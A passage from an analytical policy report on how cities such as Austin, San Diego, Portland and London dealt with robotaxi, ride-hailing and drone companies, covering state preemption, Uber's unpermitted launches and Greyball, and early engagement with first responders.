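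A fire department battalion chief told a council committee about two incidents in which a car kept approaching a fire truck with flashing lights, coming within about five feet while firefighters tried to stop it with hand signals. Swiatecki reported that in at least one other case a firefighter could not get into a car to take manual control, although this access was part of an agreed concession. Austin could only raise the matter again, whereas a city with its own permits could have made access a condition and fined the company or suspended its permit.

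Cruise cooperated in some ways. It trained first responders, said it frequently briefed them on incidents, joined a task force with a local street-safety group, and explained its planned improvements to a city commission. These activities showed several signs of working cooperation, and no law obliged Cruise to do them for the city, but they required little of the company. A week before Halloween, Rachel Castignoli of the city's transport department made a more demanding request. She emailed Cruise to ask it not to operate between 5 and 9 p.m. on the holiday, because vehicles kill more children that night than on any other.

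On 26 October, Cruise announced that it was suspending its driverless taxis nationwide to build "public trust" (Austin Monitor, 2023). California had just suspended the company's permit after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian on 2 October. The nationwide suspension therefore does not show whether Cruise would have done as Austin asked. It does show that a regulator with power over one important market can change what a company does in a city that cannot regulate it.

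Waymo stayed, so its record is better evidence of how a company behaves over time under preemption. Residents and first responders complained about its cars too. Waymo replied, in Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024), that the problem rides were a small fraction of the thousands it gave each week. It said it knew of every incident sent to the city, had trained police officers and remained in close contact with local officials. That is the company's own account, but the city's routine for handling incidents depends on such contact. According to Planning Magazine, a working group that includes transport, emergency and public-school staff records when and where a problem happened, sends the details to the company, and follows up until the fix works.

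The best evidence that preemption reduces conflict is that a city with almost no power over driverless cars can report a fault and expect the company to change its software. But preemption probably isn't why companies respond. Cruise and Waymo operated under the same Texas preemption clause, yet most of the 2023 complaints were about Cruise. Part of that gap may reflect how many cars each company had on the road and how far they drove. Still, a law that treats all companies alike can't explain why one gets on better with the city than another.

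An article in Route Fifty (2026) presents Austin as proof that government and technology companies can both gain from working together. It advises New York to make partnership the "price of entry" to New York City and to call the companies' bluff if they threaten to leave. That advice suits a government that can still refuse entry. Austin had that power over Uber until the state took it away, and the city has never had it over driverless taxi services.

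Some of Austin's conflict with the companies also played out in the press. City staff could not compel companies to hand over data, so they kept their own records of complaints and incidents. Reporters obtained and published those records, along with Castignoli's email. Bad publicity is one of the few penalties a city in this position can still help impose, but officials can't easily withdraw a news story when the company fixes the fault.

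### San Diego's campaign

San Diego's campaign began before Waymo launched its taxi service there. Waymo announced the service in November 2025. On 15 January 2026 the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which oversees for-hire vehicles for 10 cities in the county, voted 12–1 to oppose driverless services that lacked local oversight.

The board regulates taxis but could not refuse Waymo permission to operate, so it urged the governor and legislature to restore local control. It also decided to send formal protests to the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis and tried to bar the cars from serving the airport (Times of San Diego, 2026). Sean Elo-Rivera, the councilman behind the resolution, complained that taxi drivers "jump through endless hoops" while a company like Waymo gets a 20-day desk review.

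Local opinion was divided. Mayor Todd Gloria welcomed Waymo, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026), and a foundation that works with older residents called the board's vote deeply disappointing. Waymo said it prioritized engaging with local communities in each new city. Despite the protests, the company received final approval to start service, as Aere (2026) reported in August in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*.

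San Diego therefore could not block the service, as the peace argument assumes, but it kept contesting Waymo's presence after the state had settled the question. On 14 September the city council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide if and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Some members may like the service and still want cities to have a say in it.

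Two months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Local transport officials responded by again calling for more local control, and also pointed to an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). The ban supports the officials' view that the cars have serious problems, but it also shows that state control had not left Waymo unregulated. The cities' remaining grievance is that they can't decide which problems the state regulator takes up or how quickly.

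Officials in other California cities have also backed state legislation that favours local control. In 2024 San Francisco passed a resolution supporting SB 915, a bill by state senator Dave Cortese that would have let local governments regulate automated vehicles but did not become law. The Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many professional drivers, praised the city for the resolution. In September 2025 the head of Los Angeles's transport department asked the city council to support state and federal bills that favour local control (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*).

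Cortese's 2026 bill, SB 1246, would instead set penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle for obstructing emergency operations, payable to the local jurisdiction, according to a resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026). Companies that broke the bill's staffing and response rules would pay $5,000 per violation, and three violations could cost them their permit. They would also have to publish monthly reports on stoppages and response times. The bill would add the steps of the enforcement pyramid between a phone call and a ban. A company might find this easier to accept than a local veto, because no single city could shut it out.

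California's cities may campaign more than Austin partly because state agencies there accept formal protests and sometimes act on them. After the Cruise incident of October 2023, a San Francisco official said that state regulators seemed to be taking the city's complaints more seriously, according to Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024). Before 2025 no Texas agency had comparable powers over robotaxis, and the legislature had already overruled Austin on ride-hailing. If this explanation is right, Texas cities should start taking formal complaints to the state now that it has a permit system, even if the cars behave no worse than before.

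Courts have played a larger part in disputes over drones, where a court struck down Newton's ordinance and fifteen states have sued the FAA. Unions have brought some of the litigation over automated vehicles. In summer 2026, the Teamsters sued California's motor vehicle department and other state agencies over automated trucks, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

### Preemption by Congress

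The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would put states in much the same position as their cities by overriding state and local rules that prohibit the deployment of automated passenger vehicles. Washington, D.C., where these vehicles still can't operate without a driver, has the most obvious reason to worry. At a hearing in July 2026, companies generally supported a local bill to allow driverless services but objected to its limits on fleet size and its tax on miles driven. They would have less reason to accept such terms if Congress had already opened the city to them.

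The Act has stalled. A House committee left it out of its transport package in the spring, and in late summer the Eno Center judged that neither the Act nor a similar measure was likely to pass in the current session. Members of Congress facing midterm elections had little to gain from a contentious vote, and neither party had a settled position on jobs or state powers.

The transport package itself, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains a narrower form of preemption. It would let the federal trucking regulator override state laws on automated trucks if it found them stricter than federal rules. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in late July, addresses one of the cities' main complaints. It would require the federal vehicle safety agency to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles deal with first responders.

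The same agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to develop performance standards, with the stated aim of replacing the current patchwork of rules. The standards may influence states, but they could not override state law unless Congress acted.

Cities are already preparing to defend local control in Congress. The National League of Cities is working with congressional staff on automated vehicles, and NACTO advises transport departments to involve police and fire chiefs, who often make a more compelling case for local control than transport officials do. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

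## Launching before permission is granted

A company that wants to operate in a city that forbids its service can ask the city to change the rules, ask the state to override them, or start anyway, as Uber often did. Entry before permission means starting a service where it is illegal or its legality is disputed, then pressing for the rules to change. The company and the regulator begin in open conflict, and they may later agree on new terms or continue to distrust each other.

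Barry and Pollman (2016) named the wider practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business that can fully succeed only if the law changes, and plans from the outset to change it. Some do this without breaking the law. Tesla lobbied state legislatures for the right to sell cars directly to customers, and Google developed self-driving cars expecting to persuade states to open their roads. Most corporate lobbying, by contrast, protects a business that is already legal and profitable.

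### How the strategy works

Uber's version usually had five steps:

1. The company launches without a permit, arguing that rules written for taxis don't cover an app. In San Francisco, its first city, it reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand.
2. It gains users fast. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride.
3. It absorbs the fines. In Paris, Uber paid its drivers' fines and kept advertising on the radio.
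4. When officials try to enforce the law, it mobilises its users. After Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote to him within days. The state's transport secretary soon told the motor vehicle department to leave Uber's drivers alone.
5. It negotiates new rules from this stronger position. Virginia granted a temporary permit several weeks later, and Lyft got one too.

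Speed matters because a ban that would inconvenience a few hundred people in the first month may anger a large share of voters a year later. Commentators call this growing "too big to ban".

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes the same process as two stages of regulation. First, a newcomer successfully disregards the existing rules, which remain law. Politicians then write separate rules for the newcomer, creating a dual regime with one set of rules for taxis and another for ride-hailing. The paper calls this "challenger capture" because the newcomer, rather than the established industry, largely gets the terms it wants.

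They also observe that riders and drivers had little power of their own in these fights and relied on Uber or its opponents to represent them. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted an independent third party to guard against regulatory capture. Uber's petitioners were a third party, but the company had organised them and could stop doing so when their interests diverged from its own. Drivers gained less from the alliance than riders did. Lawyers took drivers' complaints about working conditions to court but had not succeeded by 2018.

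### When it should pay

Barry and Pollman's first condition is that the company can add users cheaply, reach them easily and give them a reason to act. Ride-hailing apps do well on all three. New drivers bring their own cars, and the company can contact every user through the app and often knows where they live, so it can direct complaints to the right politician. It helps if some users are rich, because American policy responds most to high earners. It also helps if others have sympathetic stories, like the drivers in Uber's New York advertisements who had struggled to pay their mortgages.

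The penalties must also be tolerable. A company can budget for civil fines, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. In some US states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile payment companies have been less willing to test the licensing rules.

A company is better off fighting local politicians than national ones or judges. It can choose which cities to enter first, lose in a few of them and still grow. Popularity is much less useful in court. The file-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo both had enthusiastic users, but lost federal copyright cases and went bankrupt.

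Portland, Oregon, threatened to fine drivers at least $2,250 for a first offence and Uber $1,500 for each driver it caught. If Uber covered both fines at the minimum, each catch would cost it $3,750. If it earned $3 per trip, it would break even when inspectors caught one trip in 1,250. A company willing to lose money to grow could tolerate being caught more often, but any company in this position would want to make its cars harder to catch.

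An illegal launch's effect on the chance of getting permission matters more than the fines. Suppose that legal operation in a city is worth 100, that the city has a 50% chance of legalising the service if the company waits, and that an illegal launch costs 10. Launching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance above 60%. But if it also makes each of 39 similar cities half a percentage point less likely to legalise the service, the company loses another 19.5, and the required chance rises to almost 80%. If those cities conclude instead that resistance is pointless, launching could be worthwhile even if the first city never legalises the service.

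These conditions fit ride-hailing better than robotaxis or delivery drones. A robotaxi company has to pay for cars and depots before it can serve more riders, its cars are easy to recognise, and it has no drivers to speak for it. A drone company that flew without approval would face a federal regulator, which local petitions are less likely to influence.

### Portland, 2014–2015

Uber had been trying to enter Portland for nearly two years, but the board that regulated taxis there kept it out. Still, Steve Novick, the city commissioner in charge of transport, had said he would consider rule changes, and the mayor's office was preparing revisions to its taxi policy. Uber increased the pressure by launching across the river in Vancouver, Washington, in July 2014, and in four Portland suburbs in November.

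On 5 December Uber launched in Portland itself without a permit. An aide to Mayor Charlie Hales said the city had been "blindsided", according to Willamette Week's *Uber, Defying City Hall, Launches Its Service in Portland Today*. Uber's local manager said residents were demanding the service. GeekWire quoted Hales objecting on grounds of public safety and fairness to the taxi companies that followed the rules. More than 7,000 people signed Uber's petition in the first four hours.

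Portland sent Uber a cease-and-desist letter and sued, and Uber had the case moved to federal court. Two weeks after the launch, the city and Uber made a deal. Uber would stop operating on 21 December while the city rewrote its rules, but it could return after 9 April even if the city had not passed new ones, as Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)*.

On 21 April 2015, Portland's city council voted 3–2 for a 120-day pilot that let both Uber and Lyft operate. It had first rejected a motion to wait for the state to act, according to Portland City Council's *Official Minutes* (2015). Uber reluctantly accepted a requirement to check that its drivers had city business licences. A taxi lobbyist warned the council that it was really making a final decision, because it would never be able to undo the pilot (Willamette Week's *Portland City Council Legalizes Uber and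 Lyft*). The council passed permanent rules in December, also by 3–2. By then, ride-hailing accounted for six in ten of the city's for-hire rides, Insurance Journal (2015) reported.

Uber became hard to ban in Portland, but most of its growth there was legal. The illegal service lasted only 17 days, far too short to replace the taxi industry, but Uber used it to secure a date after which the city could no longer keep it out. Uber then grew under temporary permission, and that growth made a later ban difficult. A city that wants a pilot to be a real trial probably needs to cap the number of cars or decide in advance which results would end it.

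Lyft did not join the December launch, but the same vote allowed it to operate, so it benefited from Uber's pressure without the lawsuit or the bad reputation. According to Governing's *For Now, Uber and Lyft Are Legal in Portland*, Commissioner Nick Fish thought competition would benefit the taxi industry but voted against the pilot, partly because he could not trust Uber after the illegal launch. If one more commissioner had reacted the same way, the pilot would have failed.

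The permanent rules look much like the dual regime that Collier, Dubal and Carter describe. Taxis had to carry $500,000 of liability insurance at all times, but ride-hailing drivers waiting for a passenger needed only $50,000 of cover per injured person. Only taxis needed cameras. Commissioner Amanda Fritz called this a capitulation in a speech printed in Willamette Week's *Amanda Fritz Lambastes Portland City Council* (2015). She said that Uber's and Lyft's lobbyists had met privately with the ordinance's main supporters several times, while taxi representatives had not. Fritz was the ordinance's fiercest opponent, but the ordinance did contain the differences she listed.

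But Portland doesn't completely fit the two-stage account. The city wrote new rules, but its pilot also loosened old ones by removing limits on taxi fares and on the number of taxis. The city also gained some control. Both taxi and ride-hailing companies had to report data on their rides, which let the city compare how they served disabled passengers. In the first four months, taxis provided 2,600 rides in wheelchair-accessible vehicles and ride-hailing companies provided 400 (City of Portland, 2015). The city also began routine inspections, whereas before it had mostly responded to complaints.

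### Greyball

On the evening of the launch, a city inspector stood outside a concert hall and ordered four Uber rides within half an hour. All four drivers cancelled. Uber had used a tool called Greyball to tag the accounts of people it suspected were officials. Isaac explains in *A Tale of Hubris and Excess* that anyone with a tagged account saw a fake version of the app, filled with cars that did not exist.

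The city described the four cancellations in its 2014 court filing, but learned the cause only when the New York Times exposed Greyball in March 2017. The Portland Bureau of Transportation then investigated. According to its *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and refused 29 ride requests between 5 and 19 December 2014. Uber removed the tags on 24 April 2015, the day the pilot began.

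Those dates came from Uber's own records, so the bureau looked for signs of later evasion. Its inspectors ordered cars through the app in the city, but at the airport they walked up to waiting drivers. If Uber had still been recognising inspectors in the app, it could have sent them its best drivers, and the city inspections would have gone better than those at the airport. The bureau found no marked difference in failure rates or in the drivers' ages and experience. This is fairly good evidence against this kind of evasion, although the bureau acknowledged that it could not prove Uber had never used Greyball again.

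Isaac's claim that Uber operated "with impunity" in Portland for three years is too strong for the period after April 2015, when Uber had a permit and city inspectors regularly found faults with its drivers' paperwork. But it reasonably describes what happened to Uber for using Greyball. The company only partly answered the bureau's questions and handed over the rest after the council issued a subpoena (Monahan, *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber*, 2017). In September 2017 the city closed the case without a penalty, having found no sign that Uber was still evading inspectors (Engadget, *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities*, 2017).

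In the enforcement game, a company is more likely to evade regulators when they are slow to detect evasion and punish it lightly. Portland took 27 months to discover the evasion and then imposed no fine. The bureau seems to have reached the same conclusion, because it recommended making deception of city officials explicitly punishable by fines, suspension or loss of the permit.

Uber still faced consequences elsewhere. By May 2017 the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Greyball, according to Fortune (2017). The Portland bureau also surveyed 60 agencies across the country. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a company had used software like Greyball to block their staff, and four said they had evidence. The replies show that distrust had spread well beyond Portland, though not how common the practice was, because agencies with suspicions may have been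 more likely to reply. Two years after Portland legalised Uber, the bureau wrote that the company's incomplete answers raised doubts about whether it could be a trustworthy partner.

### London

Illegal launches may not have been the main cause of Uber's bad relations with cities. Uber registered with Transport for London when it started there in 2012, according to Cohen's *Being ready for the next Uber*, but their relationship was stormy anyway.

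Taxi drivers argued in court that Uber's drivers were in effect using taximeters, which would have made the service an unlicensed taxi business, but they lost. Transport for London failed to impose a five-minute wait before each ride, but it did require drivers to take tests of English and local geography. It was partly worried about congestion, since the numbers of private-hire cars and licensed drivers had grown considerably. Uber fought the proposed rules with a petition, as it had in Portland. The London petition attracted 200,000 signatures and the support of the Institute of Directors, a business group.

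Transport for London later announced that it would not renew Uber's licence. When Cohen wrote in 2018, the two sides were in court over whether the company was "fit and proper" to hold one. But in 2026 Uber's app was carrying passengers in Wayve's robotaxis under London's ordinary private-hire licences.

The London case therefore suggests that asking permission first is not enough to secure cooperation, because rapid growth, angry taxi drivers and crowded streets can cause conflict even after a legal launch. But permission did change the form of the dispute. Transport for London could withhold the company's licence, so it could demand that the company show it was fit to operate, while Portland in December 2014 was pursuing individual drivers.

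Cohen argues that authorities lose influence over Uber once they let it in, because its market share grows and it can mobilise more supporters. London's experience only partly supports this. The regulator lost the argument over waiting times, but it refused to renew Uber's licence when the company was already very popular. Licences that expire may protect a city's influence better than permanent ones, because the company has to defend its record at each renewal.

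### What happened in 99 European cities

Portland and London are famous cases, so they may not be typical. Drapalova and Wegrich (2024), in *Platforms' regulatory disruptiveness and local regulatory outcomes in Europe*, coded how 99 cities in 21 countries had responded to ride-hailing and short-term rentals, represented mainly by Uber and Airbnb. This gave 198 cases for 2019, and they repeated the coding for 2022. They used city documents, court rulings, newspapers and the companies' own guidance to sort each case into one of four outcomes. The figures below are percentages of cities.

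| Outcome | Uber, 2019 | Uber, 2022 | Airbnb, 2019 | Airbnb, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | 49.5 | 15.3 | 55.6 | 43.8 |
| Enforcement of existing rules | 19.2 | 61.2 | 21.2 | 40.6 |
| Ban | 11.1 | 12.2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| No regulation | 20.2 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 13.5 |

Drapalova and Wegrich treat new rules as the sign that a platform has disrupted local regulation. Across both sectors, cities had made new rules in 52.5% of cases in 2019. By 2022 that had fallen to 29.4%, while enforcement of existing rules had risen from 20.2% to 51%. They conclude that platforms were less disruptive than people commonly believe, and that cities became more powerful over time.

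The first conclusion is well supported, at least as a correction to the idea that cities always give in. In 2019, 30 of the 99 cities either banned ride-hailing or applied their existing rules to it. The second is less certain, because new rules eventually count as existing ones. Portugal relaxed its taxi rules in 2018 to let Uber operate, so a Portuguese city applying those rules in 2022 would have been enforcing existing law, even though Uber had wanted that law. Some of the apparent shift from accommodation to enforcement may therefore come from counting earlier accommodations as existing law.

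The 99 cities are also not independent tests, because just over half are in Spain, France and Italy, and Drapalova and Wegrich found that countries mostly regulate ride-hailing at the national level. One change in French law could affect all 18 French cities in the sample. New rules also had causes other than Uber's conduct. The EU court's 2017 judgment that Uber was a transport business led several previously lenient countries, including Bulgaria and Slovakia, to regulate in 2018 and 2019.

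American cities seem to have been more accommodating. Drapalova and Wegrich cite a 2019 study by Amit Tzur of 40 US cities, of which 31 (77.5%) approved ride-hailing. These cities rarely enforced their rules harshly, even when the companies were operating illegally. The 77.5% is not comparable to the 15.3% of European cities with new rules for Uber in 2022, since a city can let Uber operate without writing new rules for it. Uber and Airbnb continued to operate in most of the European cities that enforced existing rules.

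The continents still probably differ. In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) compared the United States, Germany and Sweden and found that Uber provoked conflicts over different issues in each, which drew in different groups and helped produce different outcomes. The same launch strategy can therefore meet a weak coalition in one country and a strong one in another. Tzur's figure also doesn't show how many of the 31 cities would have approved ride-hailing if the companies had waited.

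### Whether Airbnb's quieter approach worked better

Drapalova and Wegrich infer from their results that Airbnb's low profile and cooperative attitude were more successful than Uber's aggression. If that is right, it is important evidence against launching first and fighting later. In 2019, 55 cities had new rules for short-term rentals and 49 had them for ride-hailing, but by 2022 the gap was much larger.

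But taxis were already strictly regulated, so a city that wanted to control Uber could apply its taxi rules. Few cities had rules for short-term rentals, so a city that wanted to control Airbnb usually had to write some. So we would expect more new rules for Airbnb even if the two companies had behaved identically.

New rules aren't necessarily a success for the company either. Barcelona capped the number of days owners could rent out their homes, stopped issuing licences in some areas, and fined both Airbnb and its hosts. Lisbon was enthusiastic at first but later introduced caps and stopped issuing new licences. Drapalova and Wegrich acknowledge that their coding does not distinguish tighter rules from looser ones, but say that most rule changes in earlier studies accommodated the platforms. That may be less true of cities with housing shortages.

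The figures on bans are better evidence for the inference. Eleven cities banned ride-hailing in 2019, and none banned Airbnb. But the companies also faced different opponents. Uber threatened taxi drivers, who were organised and knew what they stood to lose. Airbnb's listings grew gradually, and the tenants and neighbours they harmed might take years to notice. Airbnb's hosts were often middle-class property owners, who had more influence with local politicians than Uber's drivers did.

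Airbnb also campaigned openly at times. In 2015 it spent $8.4 million to defeat a San Francisco ballot measure that would have restricted short-term rentals, and its volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors, according to Barry and Pollman. Its approach may have depended on how much opposition it met. If so, its low profile was partly a result of good relations rather than their cause.

A fairer test would compare companies in the same business that faced the same rules and opponents. Uber and Lyft in Portland nearly meet that standard, and Lyft, which waited, did no worse than Uber. But Lyft might have waited much longer if Uber had not launched.

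## Contact with local agencies before launch

Uber launched in Portland in 2014 without a permit or agreed terms. Most robotaxi companies approach a city's agencies weeks or months before they carry passengers. Early engagement means contact of this kind, before testing or launch, including training and agreed procedures. An outsider can check for five things:

- **Notice.** The company tells the city when it will map, test and launch, and with how many cars.
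- **Named contacts.** Officials know whom to call, and that person answers.
- **Training.** Police, fire and ambulance crews get a written guide and practise on the vehicle itself.
- **Trial limits.** The company starts with few cars, a small area or a restricted group of riders.
- **Stop procedures.** The company and the crews agree how cars will keep away from an emergency, and how crews can move one that is in the way.

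Companies often take some steps to contact local agencies before launch and skip others. *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said it contacts city officials before it maps their streets and trains first responders before it tests. Waymo said it tries to reach city staff before its cars arrive.

Austin has turned most of the list into specific requests. *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a city presentation (Bray, 2025), describes data that companies can use to keep cars away from sensitive places, including hospitals, fire stations, schools and special events. In an emergency, the city's dispatch system automatically emails the companies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. These are only requests because Texas bars Austin from regulating robotaxis. "We can't regulate, but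 we do have an expectations document," Rachel Castignoli of the city's Smart Mobility Office told the Austin Monitor.

### Cause or selection

There are good reasons to think early engagement causes cooperation. A fire captain who has the company's phone number and has practised on the car can deal with a stalled robotaxi in minutes, so the incident is less likely to become a grievance. Crews who know how to report a fault also alert the company sooner. In the model of repeated dealings, cutting that delay from three periods to one lowered the patience a company needed to cooperate from 0.79 to 0.5, but faster reporting helps only if the city can also punish the company.

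The selection problem is an objection here too, because careful companies and willing cities end up working together. A company organised enough to write a guide for firefighters is probably also organised enough to fix its software, so it might have got on well with the city without any training.

Comparing companies in Austin partly separates these explanations, because every robotaxi company there operates under the same state law. The city's transport department told KXAN (2025), a local television station, that it treats every company the same and offers each the same training and information. If so, differences in preparation came mostly from the companies rather than from the city's willingness to work with them. But companies that prepared more may also have been more careful in general, so it helps to look at individual incidents and ask whether a particular phone number or training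 session changed what happened.

### Cruise and Waymo in Austin

In summer 2023, Cruise's cars were already on Austin's streets while the fire department was still trying to schedule training on them. At the end of August, Matthew McElearney, a fire department training captain, wrote to Cruise that "frankly you don't respond in a timely manner". On 20 September, Cruise provided vehicles for police, fire and ambulance crews to train on, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023). The company said it had hosted other sessions earlier in the year and had spent months expanding its training team.

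Two incidents happened shortly before the September training session. On 9 September a suspected drunk driver hit a Cruise car, which had to be towed because the company's own employees could not switch it to manual mode. Training would not have solved that problem. On 13 September five Cruise cars got stuck in a crowded intersection near an amphitheatre. A call to the company's first-responder number allowed people to take manual control and steer them out. "Not fast, but it worked," the fire department wrote in its report. The phone number was therefore useful even before the training had taken place.

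Austin fire officials had heard from San Francisco about a robotaxi that parked in front of a fire station and delayed a crew, so they asked Cruise to keep its cars away from Austin's stations. The company partly restricted routes past one of them. Austin had set up its working group on automated vehicles only that July. The group tried to identify trouble spots, but its research depended on what the companies chose to disclose, according to Urbanize Austin.

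Waymo had a longer record of preparation when it came to Austin. It wrote its first-responder guide in 2018, before opening its first commercial service, and by December 2024 it had trained more than 15,000 first responders from over 75 agencies, according to Waymo (2024). In Austin it held sessions at fire and police stations that combined classroom teaching with a close look at a parked car, Planning Magazine reported.

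Waymo also expanded in stages. It announced its plans for Austin in August 2023 (Waymo, 2023) and began driverless rides across 43 square miles in March 2024, for employees only (The Washington Times, 2024). This gave the city time to find problems while the service was still small.

Cruise drew most of the complaints in 2023, which fits the claim that early engagement helps. But differences in mileage may explain part of the gap. Cruise may also have been slow to reply to the fire department because it was growing faster than its staff could manage, and that growth would have caused trouble on the road as well.

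### What Austin had received from Tesla

Tesla contacted Austin more than a year before its launch in June 2025. What it had not done a few weeks beforehand was deliver the documents that crews were asking for. The Washington Times (2024), KXAN and Mathews together give this sequence:

| When | What Austin's agencies had from Tesla |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Discussions with city officials about a robotaxi service |
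| By December 2024 | Reported training sessions to familiarise first responders with automated vehicles |
| By May 2025 | Police participation in a training with Tesla vehicles, hosted by the state's public safety department |
| Late May 2025 | A demonstration alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street; no first-responder guide yet for the fire or transport department |

The reports disagree about whether Tesla held training sessions for first responders. The Washington Times, citing Bloomberg, wrote in December 2024 that Tesla employees had done so, while Mathews wrote five months later that Tesla had hosted none for Austin's emergency crews. The discrepancy may exist because the state hosted the session that police attended. Tesla was not yet testing automated vehicles on public streets in December, so any earlier session could hardly have prepared crews for the service it later launched.

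A spokesman for the transport department told Mathews that the department did not know whether the system Tesla was testing still needed a human driver. The city could not require Tesla to tell it, and Tesla would soon oppose giving Reuters its messages with the city, according to Reuters' *Tesla seeks to block city of Austin from releasing records* (2025).

The fire department was more comfortable. Andre Jordan, a division chief who attended the demonstration, said Tesla had been transparent and had made four changes to its launch plans that reassured the department. "I believe them," Jordan said of the company's promise to deliver guides and training. This is good evidence that contact before launch can change a company's plans even when a city has no power to demand changes. But Jordan would not say what the four changes were, calling them Tesla's business information, so outsiders could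 not judge whether they mattered.

Jordan was also reassured that the first robotaxis were nearly ordinary Model Ys, which firefighters already knew. But the similarity makes it harder for a crew to tell straight away whether a car has a driver, so Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* explains how to distinguish a robotaxi from other Model Ys by its gold lettering and the shape of its front and rear.

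Seven Democratic state lawmakers asked Tesla to wait until September, when a new law would require companies to file a first-responder plan, according to CultureMap Austin. Tesla launched in June anyway but kept the service small. Axios Austin (2025) reported that the first riders were a handful of influencers and investors, who paid a flat fare of $4.20. In early August, Bray counted about 20 Tesla vehicles and more than 100 Waymos in the city.

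Tesla was therefore late with its guide but careful about trial limits. Its launch is also a weak test of whether late preparation does harm, because the fleet was small and crews had few occasions to need the guide. If each car had the same risk of blocking a fire engine, Waymo's fleet would have blocked engines at least five times as often as Tesla's, regardless of how well Waymo had trained the firefighters.

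### The same companies in other cities

Tesla's dealings with California suggest that it also communicates poorly with regulators outside Austin. In July 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla was getting permission to launch in the San Francisco Bay Area and would probably be operating there within a month or two. Reuters' *Musk's robotaxi plans for San Francisco alarmed, confused regulators, emails show* (2025) describes state regulators' reaction. California gives its regulators far more power than Austin has, so weak local authority can't be the only reason for the poor communication.

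Tesla was better prepared by the time it launched in Dallas on 19 April 2026. Before the launch, it told the city's transport director about its plans and went through its interaction plan and emergency guide with first responders, according to the City of Dallas' *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (2026). Tesla may have learned from Austin. It also had a new reason to have the documents ready, because Texas would require state authorization, including a first-responder plan, from 28 May.

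Waymo started service in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston under the same state law in the last week of February 2026. It had met San Antonio's police and fire departments in late 2025, and both had received training and a quick-reference guide. In Dallas, emergency officials were still working out their protocols in early March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Waymo may have put more effort into San Antonio, or San Antonio may have been quicker to turn Waymo's material into instructions. Either way, a company's general policy of early contact does not guarantee that every fire department will be ready at launch.

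### Arizona

Arizona, where the rules were very light, also allows a comparison between companies under one law. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey created an oversight committee that could decide on further regulation. According to Self Driving Cars 360's *What can S.F. learn from Waymo in Arizona?*, the committee's only documented meeting, in August 2016, lasted 42 minutes and included a presentation called "Autonomous Vehicles 101". State law set no standards for reporting data on automated vehicles.

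Waymo tested self-driving cars in Chandler, and Uber tested them in neighbouring Tempe. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and the state suspended Uber's testing. Waymo stayed, and in 2020 it began offering a fully driverless service in the Phoenix area.

Waymo's preparation probably doesn't explain the difference. The first-responder guide it produced the same year covers what firefighters should do with a car that has already stopped, and has no effect on whether the car brakes for a pedestrian. If Waymo's cars were safer, it is more likely that the same caution led the company to produce both the guide and the safer cars, which is the selection that the objection describes. A single death is also too little evidence to say how much more careful one company was than another.

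Arizona's hands-off approach had left the state with few options between welcoming a company and suspending it. Early engagement with Tempe could not have solved that problem by itself. Even if the city had known whom to call, someone would still have needed to be able to set conditions on testing before a crash.

Good relations with officials did not win over all residents. People attacked Waymo's vans with rocks and knives in 2018, and residents complained to city officials about safety and lost jobs. Training the fire department does not address the concern about jobs.

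The death did not permanently turn Tempe against robotaxis. The city manages more than five and a half miles of downtown kerb, which it now uses to influence where robotaxis can stop. Its transport director, Eric Iwersen, told Planning Magazine that robotaxis had neither increased nor reduced congestion. Tempe seems to have judged later companies on their own conduct, which is encouraging for a careful company that arrives after a careless one.

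### Drones and the people underneath

The people most affected by delivery drones are usually residents under the flight path rather than first responders, and many of those residents will never order anything. A company can brief every agency in town and still surprise residents with the noise. Because the federal government controls the airspace, the city can do little for them beyond influencing where the drones launch.

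Wing's drones met different receptions in Canberra and in Christiansburg, Virginia. In Canberra, residents complained about the noise and a parliamentary inquiry examined the service. In Christiansburg, Wing flew as part of a federal pilot programme, with a local partner and a survey of residents. Complaints come from people who are already annoyed, while a survey can reach people who would not contact the company themselves, so a count of complaints in one town can't be compared directly with a survey in another.

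The pilot programme for drones ran from 2017 to 2020 and put state, local and tribal governments in the lead, with companies as partners. This reversed the usual order, in which a company gets federal approval and the city adapts. A local government that leads a trial can ask where drones should fly before anyone builds a launch site.

But the programme is poor evidence that early engagement causes cooperation. Governments joined because they wanted drones, so we would expect better relations inside the programme than outside it even if early contact had no effect. A fairer test would compare the governments that took part with similar ones that applied and were turned down, since both groups wanted to join.

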